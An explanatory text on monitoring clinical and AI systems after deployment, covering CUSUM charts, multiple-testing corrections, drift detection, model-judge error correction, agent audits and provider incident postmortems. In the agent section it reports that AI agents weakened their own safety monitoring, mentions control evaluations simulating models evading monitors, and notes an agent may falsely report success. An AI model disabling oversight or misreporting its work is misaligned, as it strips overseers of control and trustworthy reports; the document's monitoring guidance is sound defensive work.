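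| True change in sensitivity | Three-sigma rule, average weeks to an alarm | CUSUM, average weeks to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| Falls by about 2 points | 155 | 38 |
| Falls by about 4 points | 44 | 10 |
| Falls by about 11 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects the 4-point fall more than four times as fast as the three-sigma rule and raises fewer false alarms. After such a fall, the model misses four to five extra patients a week, which adds up to about 150 between the CUSUM's alarm and the three-sigma rule's. The three-sigma rule is slightly faster for a sudden collapse, and according to the chapter, people often run both. These figures assume that the baseline is exact and that weeks are independent, and a flu outbreak would violate the second assumption.

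The monthly warning limit of 78% would usually catch a 4-point fall sooner, within a month or two. But it produces one or two false alarms a year, compared with one in about nine years for this CUSUM. Lowering h would make the CUSUM faster but cause more false alarms. A 4-point fall is within the hospital's tolerated loss of 5 points, so the alarm should start an investigation rather than a rollback.

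After a repair, the team can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. This "head start" cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-error fall from 10.4 weeks to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms drops only from 465 weeks to 430.

The chart can also update after every patient. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a version for surgery in which each case adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of its outcome under the bad rate divided by the probability under the good rate. For the hospital, each patient the model misses adds ln(0.24/0.20), or 0.18, and each patient it catches subtracts 0.05. The sum tends to fall when the model misses 20% of patients and to rise when it misses 24%.

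Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, applied CUSUM charts to past records from a maternity unit in Bristol to track the rate of low Apgar scores, a sign that a newborn is in poor condition. The rate had been 0.44% in 2001–2004. For 2005, the charts raised four alarms for rising rates, and the year ended with 27 cases, ten more than expected. Chance may explain some of the alarms. In their simulations, the chart for first-time mothers raised a false alarm for a rise about once in 1,730 births, and the unit had nearly 2,000 such births that year. They treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, starting with whether the data are accurate.

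Teams can apply a CUSUM to a model's outputs while they wait for outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, did this for commercial chest X-ray tools, looking for findings that a tool had begun to report too often or too rarely. At one site, the researchers could not analyse the monitoring data because the platform kept them for only 30 days. Hospitals should keep such data at least until the slowest outcomes are known.

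### False alarms from many checks

A hospital that monitors 50 variables a day, testing each at the 5% significance level, will get an average of 2.5 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on 92% of days. Variables such as pulse and blood pressure are related, so the false alarms will come in clusters, but the average stays the same. Leest and colleagues list alert fatigue among the main problems that practitioners report.

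The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each variable then needs a p-value below 0.001, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%, but the tests miss more real changes. Singh claims that the correction greatly reduced false alarms in his experiment, but his results can't show what it does. His tables give identical numbers with and without the correction. They also show the KS test raising an alarm on less than one day in 30, when 14 independent tests at the 5% level should raise at least one on about half of all days.

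False-discovery control is less strict because it limits the average share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. In the most common method, Benjamini-Hochberg, the software sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002, and so on. It finds the last p-value under its limit and flags that variable and all those before it. Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.0035 and 0.03, and the rest are over their limits. Bonferroni flags one variable, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags four. Benjamini-Hochberg is useful when a single fault, such as a broken laboratory feed, affects several variables at once.

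Neither method deals with repetition over time. If a team looks at accumulating data every day and stops at the first p-value under 5%, it will eventually get a false alarm even from a healthy model. Anytime-valid tests solve this by keeping their error rate however often someone looks. One such test works like a bet against the model. The hospital starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 for each deteriorating patient the model misses, and multiplies it by 0.95 for each one it catches. (The logarithms of these factors are the weights in the patient-by-patient CUSUM.) If sensitivity is still 80%, the average factor is

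$$0.2 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95 = 1$$

so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can check after every patient for years and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in total.

The drawback is that the stake shrinks while the model does well. After a good year it is close to zero, and a fall to 76% that began then would take more than a year to detect. A CUSUM avoids this because its sum can't go below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. The hospital could also divide its stake and start a new bet each month.

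Dolin and colleagues point to two methods that combine these ideas for organisations with many monitors. SAFFRON spreads an error budget over an unending series of tests, and e-BH applies the Benjamini-Hochberg ranking to stakes like the one above instead of p-values. Statistical corrections don't ensure that an alarm matters, so a hospital can also cut its alarms by not testing variables that nobody would act on.

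### A two-stage proposal

Dolin and colleagues arrange these tests in sequence. The first stage tests whether the data have changed:

$$H_0: p_0 = p_1 \qquad\qquad H_1: p_0 \neq p_1$$

where p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the data before and after deployment. A test for covariate shift needs only the inputs, while a test for concept drift also needs outcomes. If the first stage finds a significant change, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than τ. If it has, the team looks for the subgroups with the largest fall, collects more outcomes for them and recalibrates the model.

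The second stage also tests for declines in performance that overall accuracy can miss. The team marks each prediction as right or wrong, then tests whether the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correctness has changed. For example, if the model becomes worse for patients over 80 and better for everyone else, overall accuracy may stay the same, but a larger share of the errors will be in patients over 80.

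The tests' main attraction is that each has a stated error rate, which an auditor or regulator can check. Dolin and colleagues compare the tests with three alternatives. Models that update themselves continuously need frequent ground truth and have no fixed version to audit. Bayesian change-point detection, which calculates the probability that a change has just occurred, needs good prior estimates and doesn't locate the change. Conformal methods, which track how unusual new cases are, assume that the order of cases doesn't matter, but in hospitals it often does. Dolin and colleagues' own tests have a similar weakness because they assume that cases within each period are independent. Their position paper includes no trial of the whole sequence.

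Making the second stage depend on the first is also risky. The drift test can miss a small but harmful change, especially with many variables and few patients, and then nobody would test performance. It seems better to measure performance on a fixed schedule regardless of the drift results, and to measure it early if there is a drift alarm. The team should also confirm any finding about the worst subgroup on new cases, because the worst of 100 subgroups will look bad by chance alone.

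### Whether drift alarms track real losses

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. Their drift detector, which combined image features with the model's outputs, raised an alarm during the first wave of the pandemic, after a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, stayed about the same.

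Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor data as well as performance. A hospital that only wants to know whether the model has become less accurate could fairly call an alert about changed data a false alarm if average performance has held steady. But an average over 14 findings can hide a loss on one of them, and in the artificial shifts they created, scores for single findings moved more than the averages. Sample size also mattered a great deal. With 4,000 X-rays, which some clinics need months to take, a detector picked up a 40% increase in the proportion of male patients, but with 500 the change never reached significance.

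Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, found a closer link between drift and harm. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their detector detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. It also found none when it compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, but a 14-day rolling window revealed a shift in April 2020. The detected shifts reduced performance, but the study doesn't show how many harmful shifts the detector missed.

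Badea and colleagues showed more directly that a test can detect a change that does no harm. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray models in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs couldn't change. An MMD test on those features raised an alarm in all six trials, while the same test on the outputs raised none. They then applied 30 artificial changes to the images, such as blur and lower contrast. The test on internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the test on outputs did so in 52%.

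The change in the average predicted probability gave the best forecast of how much the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, would worsen. Internal features were no better than a simple average of past losses for forecasting this, but they gave the best forecast of losses in AUROC. No single drift measure will therefore predict every kind of performance loss. The two models were mediocre on these images (AUROC 0.73 and 0.71), although the result about harmless changes held for two better models. Blur added by software is also a poor substitute for the changes caused by a new scanner or a new disease.

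The benefit of a drift alarm also depends on the response it triggers. In the Toronto simulation, updating the model after a drift alarm worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. Subasri and colleagues chose the update settings after trying many, so other hospitals may see a smaller benefit. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, got mixed results with artificial data. Their models learned continuously, and a drift alarm reset them. Resets helped after severe drift but often did more harm than good after mild drift. On one dataset, the models had higher error when the detector had correctly found the drift. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and detector, and with lower error in two.

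The two studies are compatible because the pandemic was a large change and the Toronto team updated an existing model with recent data, whereas Vaquet and Hinder discarded what the model had learned. A false alarm does much less harm if the maintainers train a candidate model, test it and keep the old one unless the candidate is better. Automatic retraining after every alarm is hard to justify on this evidence.

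### When the model changes the outcome

Measured performance can also be misleading once nurses act on the alerts. If a nurse responds to an alert with treatment that prevents the patient from deteriorating, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

Suppose the hospital's alerts go live and nurses prevent 30% of the 400 deteriorations the model catches each month. The records now show 280 correct alerts out of 1,600, and 100 missed patients. The share of correct alerts drops from 25% to 17.5%, just under the action limit of 18%, and sensitivity drops from 80% to 74%. If the nurses prevented half of the deteriorations, measured sensitivity would be 67%, and the hospital might roll back a model that helps prevent 200 deteriorations a month. Retraining on these records would be worse, because the new model would learn that the patients who most need an alert are at low risk.

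The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when an alert prompts the orders that count as proof of sepsis. Better statistics can't remove either bias, because the records don't show what would have happened without the alert. Dolin and colleagues leave questions of cause to future work, and their performance test would show a decline because of the cases the hospital prevented.

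One solution is to withhold alerts from a random sample of patients, but for this model that would cause serious harm. Withholding alerts from 5% of admissions would leave about 25 deteriorating patients a month for measuring sensitivity, with a margin of error of 16 percentage points. About six of them could have avoided deteriorating if alerts had been sent. A lender could run this kind of test on a marketing model, but a hospital probably couldn't justify it unless it seriously doubted that the alerts helped.

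A cheaper option is for the hospital to record what nurses do after each alert and have doctors judge, for a sample of cases, whether the patient was at risk. The hospital can also track the total number of patients who deteriorate, adjusted for how ill they were on arrival. In the example with 30% prevention, the total falls from 500 to 380 a month when the alerts start. If it later rises back towards 500, the model may have become less accurate, or the nurses may have stopped responding to its alerts.

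## Automated checks on language models and agents

When a hospital's model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, staff can later check the prediction against what happened. A discharge summary drafted by a language model has many acceptable versions, and if it leaves out an allergy, often no later event reveals the omission. An automated check therefore has to look for specific faults, such as a drug that doesn't appear in the patient's record, or pass the text to a reader, which may be another model.

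Because a language model's output varies from one run to the next, a single bad draft could be due to chance or be the first sign of a new fault.

Many hospitals would send the text to a supplier's model, and the supplier can change how the model behaves without telling them. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it doesn't alter a released model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without changing the version number. Even so, an upgrade to the software that runs the model degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025. A contract that names a fixed version protects the hospital from a change of model, but the answers can still get worse when the supplier updates the software that runs it.

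Agents add a further difficulty because errors accumulate over many actions. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete a 50-step task without error only about 61% of the time.

### Filters, slower analysis and log reviews

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes how large providers check live traffic in layers. Fast filters screen each request and answer as it passes. Slower classifiers then analyse the flagged conversations, using more computation because no user is waiting. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast filters can't recognise.

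Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them break its rules. A fast filter that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 10,790 conversations, of which only 7% break the rules. If a slower classifier then checks the flagged conversations and keeps 95% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms, 1,260 remain, and 60% of them are real violations. The slower classifier has to run on only about 1% of the traffic, but it never sees the 200 violations that the fast filter missed, so someone has to look at unflagged traffic too.

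Anthropic checked its safety filters using Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) had a model score a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the filters' results for each group. The two mostly agreed (the correlation was 0.71). Where they differed, the filters had often flagged harmless requests, including help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The filters also missed conversations that the model found concerning. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A missed conversation isn't always harmful, since the assistant may have refused the request. The comparison also treats the scoring model's judgment as correct, so it can't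 reveal errors that the model and the filters share.

A hospital can build the same layers on a smaller scale. A live filter might compare every drug and dose in a draft summary with the patient's record and hold the draft if any don't match. Overnight, a slower check could reread the held drafts and a few hundred others chosen at random. A monthly study of the logs could show whether one ward's summaries fail more often than other wards'.

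Public documents reveal little about how thoroughly providers do any of this. *Open Problems* surveyed the safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six describe output monitoring explicitly and five only vaguely. According to the survey, Anthropic's framework doesn't mention user monitoring, but Tamkin and colleagues describe linking some results to individual accounts, so a company may do monitoring that its framework leaves out. Automated checks also leave many incidents for people to report. *Open Problems* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

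### Rerunning a fixed prompt set

The team should rerun the fixed prompt set from its baseline on a schedule, perhaps weekly, to catch unannounced changes by the supplier. It should also rerun the set whenever it changes the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieves or the surrounding software.

Because the prompts stay the same, the team can compare results record by record, which is more sensitive than comparing averages. Suppose 180 of 200 summaries pass before a prompt change and 170 pass afterwards. If the two runs had used different records, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. With the same records, the team can see that 14 summaries went from pass to fail and four went from fail to pass. If the change had no effect, flips in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur only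 about 3% of the time.

Smaller drops take many more cases to detect. A team comparing separate samples would need about 1,800 graded summaries in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%. A prompt set also can't measure a quality that nobody thought to grade, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users.

### Model judges and their errors

Doctors can't grade a thousand summaries after every prompt change, so teams give most of the work to a model judge. It receives the patient's record, the summary and a rubric, and returns a verdict on each item. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that model judges tend to score longer answers and answers like their own higher. The researchers recommend using a judge from a different model family than the system it grades, and consider expert-labelled answers essential for checking the judge.

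A team can use those labelled answers to correct the judge's counts. The judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries it flags, and its specificity is the share of good summaries it leaves alone. As in the flu example, the team can then work back from the share flagged to the true share:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

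Suppose the judge flags 3% of summaries, its sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 98%. The true rate is

$$\frac{0.03 + 0.98 - 1}{0.70 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.68} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5%, half the flagged rate. Out of 10,000 summaries, 147 are faulty. The judge catches 103 of them, misses 44 and wrongly flags 197 good ones, so about two thirds of its flags are false.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 99% instead of 98%, the same 3% would mean a true rate of 2.9%, and with 97% it would mean zero. If the hospital measured specificity on 500 good summaries, the margin of error would be 1.2 percentage points, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3.2%. Doctors who read 500 random summaries would get within about one point of the true rate, so human sampling gives the better estimate when faults are this rare.

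The judge is more useful for detecting change. On 10,000 summaries a month, a rise in the flagged rate from 3% to 4% is far too large to be chance. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the true fault rate has about doubled, from 1.5% to 2.9%. But the flagged rate would rise by the same amount if the true rate stayed at 1.5% and the judge's specificity fell from 98% to 97%, perhaps because a prompt change had altered the style of the summaries. The hospital should therefore keep the judge on a fixed version and have doctors label a fresh sample whenever the tool or the judge changes.

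A high rate of agreement with experts is weak evidence that a judge works. The judge in this example is correct on 97.6% of summaries, but a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 98.5%. Sensitivity and specificity, measured on text like the hospital's own, are better figures to ask a vendor for.

The experts' labels are also imperfect. According to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, two physicians' ratings often differ by 30% to 40% or more. Even small labeling errors matter when faults are rare. If a doctor found all 147 faulty summaries but also marked 2% of the good ones as faulty, a perfect judge would appear to catch only 43% of the faults. As with the baseline, two doctors should label each case independently, and a third should settle their disagreements.

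Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, ask who should audit a model that is used to audit other systems. They treat monitoring as a statistical problem, in which the team estimates the risk that a system is breaking a stated requirement and reports the uncertainty. The correction above is a small example of this. The approach only works if someone has defined a fault precisely, and they point out that definitions of safety are often much vaguer than definitions of fairness.

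Adding judges helps less when they miss the same faults. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest having several independent AI checks clear low-risk answers and send doubtful ones to clinicians. Two judges that each miss 30% of faults would together miss 9% if their errors were independent, though they would wrongly flag about twice as many good summaries as one judge would. If both fail on the same kind of summary, they could still miss nearly 30%, and no clinician would see those cases.

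### Checking what an agent did

An agent that books follow-up appointments might read the discharge summary, choose a clinic, look up free slots, book one and write to the patient. Its final message may report success even if it chose the wrong clinic. A better check is to query the appointment system and confirm that the patient has exactly one appointment, at the clinic the doctor named and within the period the doctor asked for. Ordinary code can do this without a model judge.

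The agent may have opened three other patients' records along the way, which would show up in a log of each step but not in the result. *Open Problems* lists agents' actions and changes to their tasks or permissions as context that investigators need, but warns that current agents' memory systems may not preserve enough of it. With a full log, the hospital can set action limits for agents as it does for other systems. For example, it might investigate if the average number of steps per booking doubles, and stop the agent immediately if the agent calls a tool outside its permitted list.

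The agent must not have access to the log or the monitoring software, because agents at OpenAI weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while doing routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Vadlamani and colleagues also describe "control evaluations", in which researchers simulate a model trying to get past the monitoring.

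### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, shows how a well-resourced provider can miss a loss of quality for weeks. Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August. These reports looked like normal variation at first, and Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its engineers found three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

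| Fault | Began | Models affected | Share of requests | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix from 4 September |
| Servers produced corrupted text | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given | Rollback on 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given | Rollbacks from 4 September |

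The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. It stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers misrouted many more of them. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Some had far more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a deployer needs a baseline from the platform it uses.

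The second fault came from a server misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

Until August 2025, a workaround hid the third bug. Anthropic had added the workaround after finding, in December 2024, that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable next word because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on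 Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. The company also replaced the shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups of users all missed the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer could still pass. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the complaints look random. Staff knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change.

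Averaging scores across servers would have made the first fault hard to see even in a test on the live service. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts scores 80% on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall score by 0.16 points, while chance alone moves it by up to 2.5 points in either direction. Running the same prompts on each group of servers separately would show a gap of 20 points.

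Anthropic has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and it added a check for unexpected characters before release. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to build better tools for investigating user reports. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began, although the routing fix was still rolling out to Amazon's service.

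### Three more faults in 2026

Quality complaints returned in March 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes to its products. This time the models and the servers behind them worked normally, so a test that sent prompts directly to the models would have found nothing wrong.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long waits had made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. The tests had detected the drop in quality, but the company misjudged how much it would matter to users.

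The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. A prompt set made of single questions can't catch a fault like this, so the team would need scripted sessions that include a pause of more than an hour.

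On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, one test in a wider set showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says it will run a broad set of tests for each model after every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each request. It will also remove lines one at a time to measure their effects, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. As part of its investigation, Anthropic had two of its models review the code that caused the memory bug, with the related code for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is little evidence of either model's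 general reliability, but the result is a reason to recheck a model used as a judge whenever its version changes.

Anthropic lost some trust because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

### Reading logs without exposing users

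Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can see users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault. *Open Problems* recommends getting users' informed consent or rigorously anonymising their data, but says that collecting less data can leave investigators unable to trace an incident. It also cites research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from anonymised data.

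Clio is one attempt to monitor conversations while protecting users' privacy. A model first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar conversations and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes any summary that contains private information. Analysts see the summaries rather than the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

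In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of its output from 5,000 real conversations found no group summaries with private information. By design, however, Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops two privacy protections that it applies in research on usage, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic used this approach to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation in the network had broken the rules.

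It is disputed whether Clio's privacy protections hold against a determined attacker. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an attacker could recover the medical history from up to 65% of artificial medical chats, and that the model checking for privacy failed to detect major leaks. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

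The question became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic let three outside research groups study usage through the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, and published the aggregate data. An additional audit reported that testers could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover attackers among the outside researchers or their acquaintances. They want formal guarantees, which mathematically limit what the output can reveal about any one person. Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees difficult to apply to free-text summaries. Until that changes, it seems safer to treat these summaries as sensitive than to publish them as anonymous.

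This problem is easier for hospitals in one respect, because their clinicians already have authority to read patients' records. A hospital can keep the full text of prompts and summaries inside the record system, under the same access rules, and give outside maintainers only the version numbers, check results and error counts. When a check fails, a named clinician can open the case and send the maintainers an edited example. The hospital can delete the text once it no longer needs it for investigations and keep the counts for years, as long as no count covers a group small enough to identify a patient.

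## Scheduled human review and reports from users

In a scheduled review, people read a sample of a system's outputs at fixed intervals, along with any complaints and corrections since the last review. In a hospital, clinicians who are allowed to read the records can find faults that no program was written to detect. These reviews are slow and expensive, and reviewers make mistakes too.

### What people notice

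Suppose the hospital's tool drafts discharge summaries that pass every check for invented drugs and missing allergies. A family doctor then complains that the summaries no longer list who should follow up on a pending blood test. Every fact in them is correct, but nobody had included follow-up in the rubric, so the omission didn't lower the scores.

People can also see how their colleagues use a system. A dashboard may show that doctors sign 99% of drafts unchanged, while a visitor to the ward may see that they sign them unread at the end of a shift. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight and applies it to four example systems. In the radiology example, reviewers look for time that staff lose to false alerts and workarounds. Rao and colleagues report a harder problem raised by participants at the NIST workshops. Staff with an approved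 AI tool may still put some questions to another service through a personal account. The employer's monitoring doesn't capture those questions, but staff might mention them in an interview.

Sometimes the criterion itself is wrong. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines several failures of clinical AI, including a risk algorithm that was based on cost and disadvantaged Black patients. Such an algorithm could have passed a check that compared predicted costs with actual costs. To find the problem, someone had to ask whether cost was a good measure of who needed care.

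### A review cycle

The hospital's tool writes 10,000 summaries a month, and about 150 of them (1.5%) have a serious fault. At the start of each review, a program picks 300 summaries at random, then another 100 from groups where faults are more likely or more dangerous, such as patients on ten or more drugs, drafts that the model judge flagged, and wards that have just started using the tool.

The team should count the two samples separately. If reviewers find four faults in the random sample of 300 cases and six in the risk-based sample of 100, the best estimate of the overall fault rate is 4 out of 300, or 1.3%. Pooling the samples would give 10 out of 400, or 2.5%, and the rate would appear to rise whenever the team got better at choosing risky cases.

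Two doctors then grade each summary against the patient's record. They don't see the judge's verdict, the software version or each other's grades, and a third doctor settles disagreements. For a predictive model, reviewers should decide whether the patient was at risk before they see the model's score. Each doctor should also grade as if nobody else were checking. Gaube and colleagues analysed a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that sharing responsibility would lead neither to take it.

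Duplicate grading also gives a rough idea of what both doctors missed. Suppose that over three months they read 900 summaries, each marks nine as faulty, and they agree on six. They agree on 99% of all summaries, but on only half of the 12 that either of them marked. (Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0.66, where 1 is perfect.) If all 12 faults are real, the second doctor found six of the first doctor's nine, which suggests that she finds about two thirds of all faults. Her own nine would then be two thirds of the total:

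$$\frac{9 \times 9}{6} = 13.5$$

So there were probably 13 or 14 faults, including one or two that neither doctor found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is imprecise with numbers this small, and it is too low if both doctors tend to miss the same kind of fault.

Next, the team compares the result with the baseline. At a baseline rate of 1.5%, a random sample of 300 should contain four or five faults, and chance alone will produce ten or more only about once in five years of monthly reviews. Ten is therefore a reasonable action limit. If the fault rate tripled, the review would catch it in almost nine months out of ten, but if the rate only doubled, the review would catch it in about four out of ten.

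The doctors' standards may also change. To check this, the team can mix 30 summaries from the baseline into each batch. If the doctors now fail summaries they once passed, they have become stricter, and the tool may be no worse than before.

The team then studies corrections and complaints. If doctors corrected 20% of drafts in the first month and only 5% a year later, the tool may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading the drafts. An unchanged fault rate in the random sample suggests that the doctors have stopped reading. Cases where clinicians and the system disagree are particularly informative. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, an account of how an NHS trust built a checklist for AI projects, drew on a study of such disagreements during the launch of a fracture-detection tool.

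Finally, a named person decides whether to leave the tool alone, investigate it, restrict it or change the rubric, and records the reason. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* recommends a registry that lists each tool's version, the people responsible for it and the date of its last review, which makes overdue reviews easy to spot.

### How many cases to read

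Suppose the reviewers find no faults at all in 300 random summaries. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

The hospital can then be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. There could still be almost 100 faulty summaries a month. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, or ten a month, the reviewers would need to check about 3,000 summaries without finding a fault. If they do find faults, they need to check more summaries to be equally confident.

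| Faults found | Random cases needed to rule out a rate of 1% | Random cases needed to rule out a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

If two doctors each spend ten minutes on every summary, 300 summaries take 100 hours and 3,000 take 1,000 hours, which is roughly a month's work for six doctors. The hospital could instead combine ten months of clean samples, but only if neither the tool nor its use changed much in that time.

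Random review is therefore a poor defence against rare but serious faults. If a program can recognise the fault, it is better to have one compare every dose with the patient's record. Otherwise, the team can review only the cases where the fault could occur. For example, if a fault can affect only the 500 patients a month who take blood thinners, doctors could read all 500 summaries once and count the faults.

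### How often to review

Published frameworks disagree about the interval. Gaube and colleagues give weekly or monthly review as examples for spotting trends in air traffic control and radiology, and quarterly review for automated insulin delivery. In all three, a safety incident also triggers a review. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a US framework for AI in criminal justice, calls for reassessing systems of substantial risk once a year. It also requires a full reassessment immediately after any of five events:

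- an update changes the system's core functions or decision logic
- an agency uses the system for a new purpose or population
- the system behaves unexpectedly or performs worse
- someone identifies bias or another threat to people's rights
- relevant laws or policies change

Neither framework offers evidence that its review interval works better than another, and Rao and colleagues list the best interval among the field's open questions. The event triggers are easier to defend, because a new version or a new group of users is an obvious reason to doubt old results. But an agency that reviews its system only once a year may not notice that the system is performing worse, so the triggers still depend on monitoring between reviews.

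Without direct evidence, a team can still estimate how many extra faulty summaries would go out under each review interval. If the hospital's fault rate doubles, the tool produces 150 extra faulty summaries a month. On average, the change happens halfway between two reviews, so about 75 extra faulty summaries go out before the next monthly review and about 900 before the next annual one. The monthly figure is too low, because a sample of 300 reveals a doubling only about 40% of the time. Allowing for missed detections, the average is nearly 300 extra faulty summaries.

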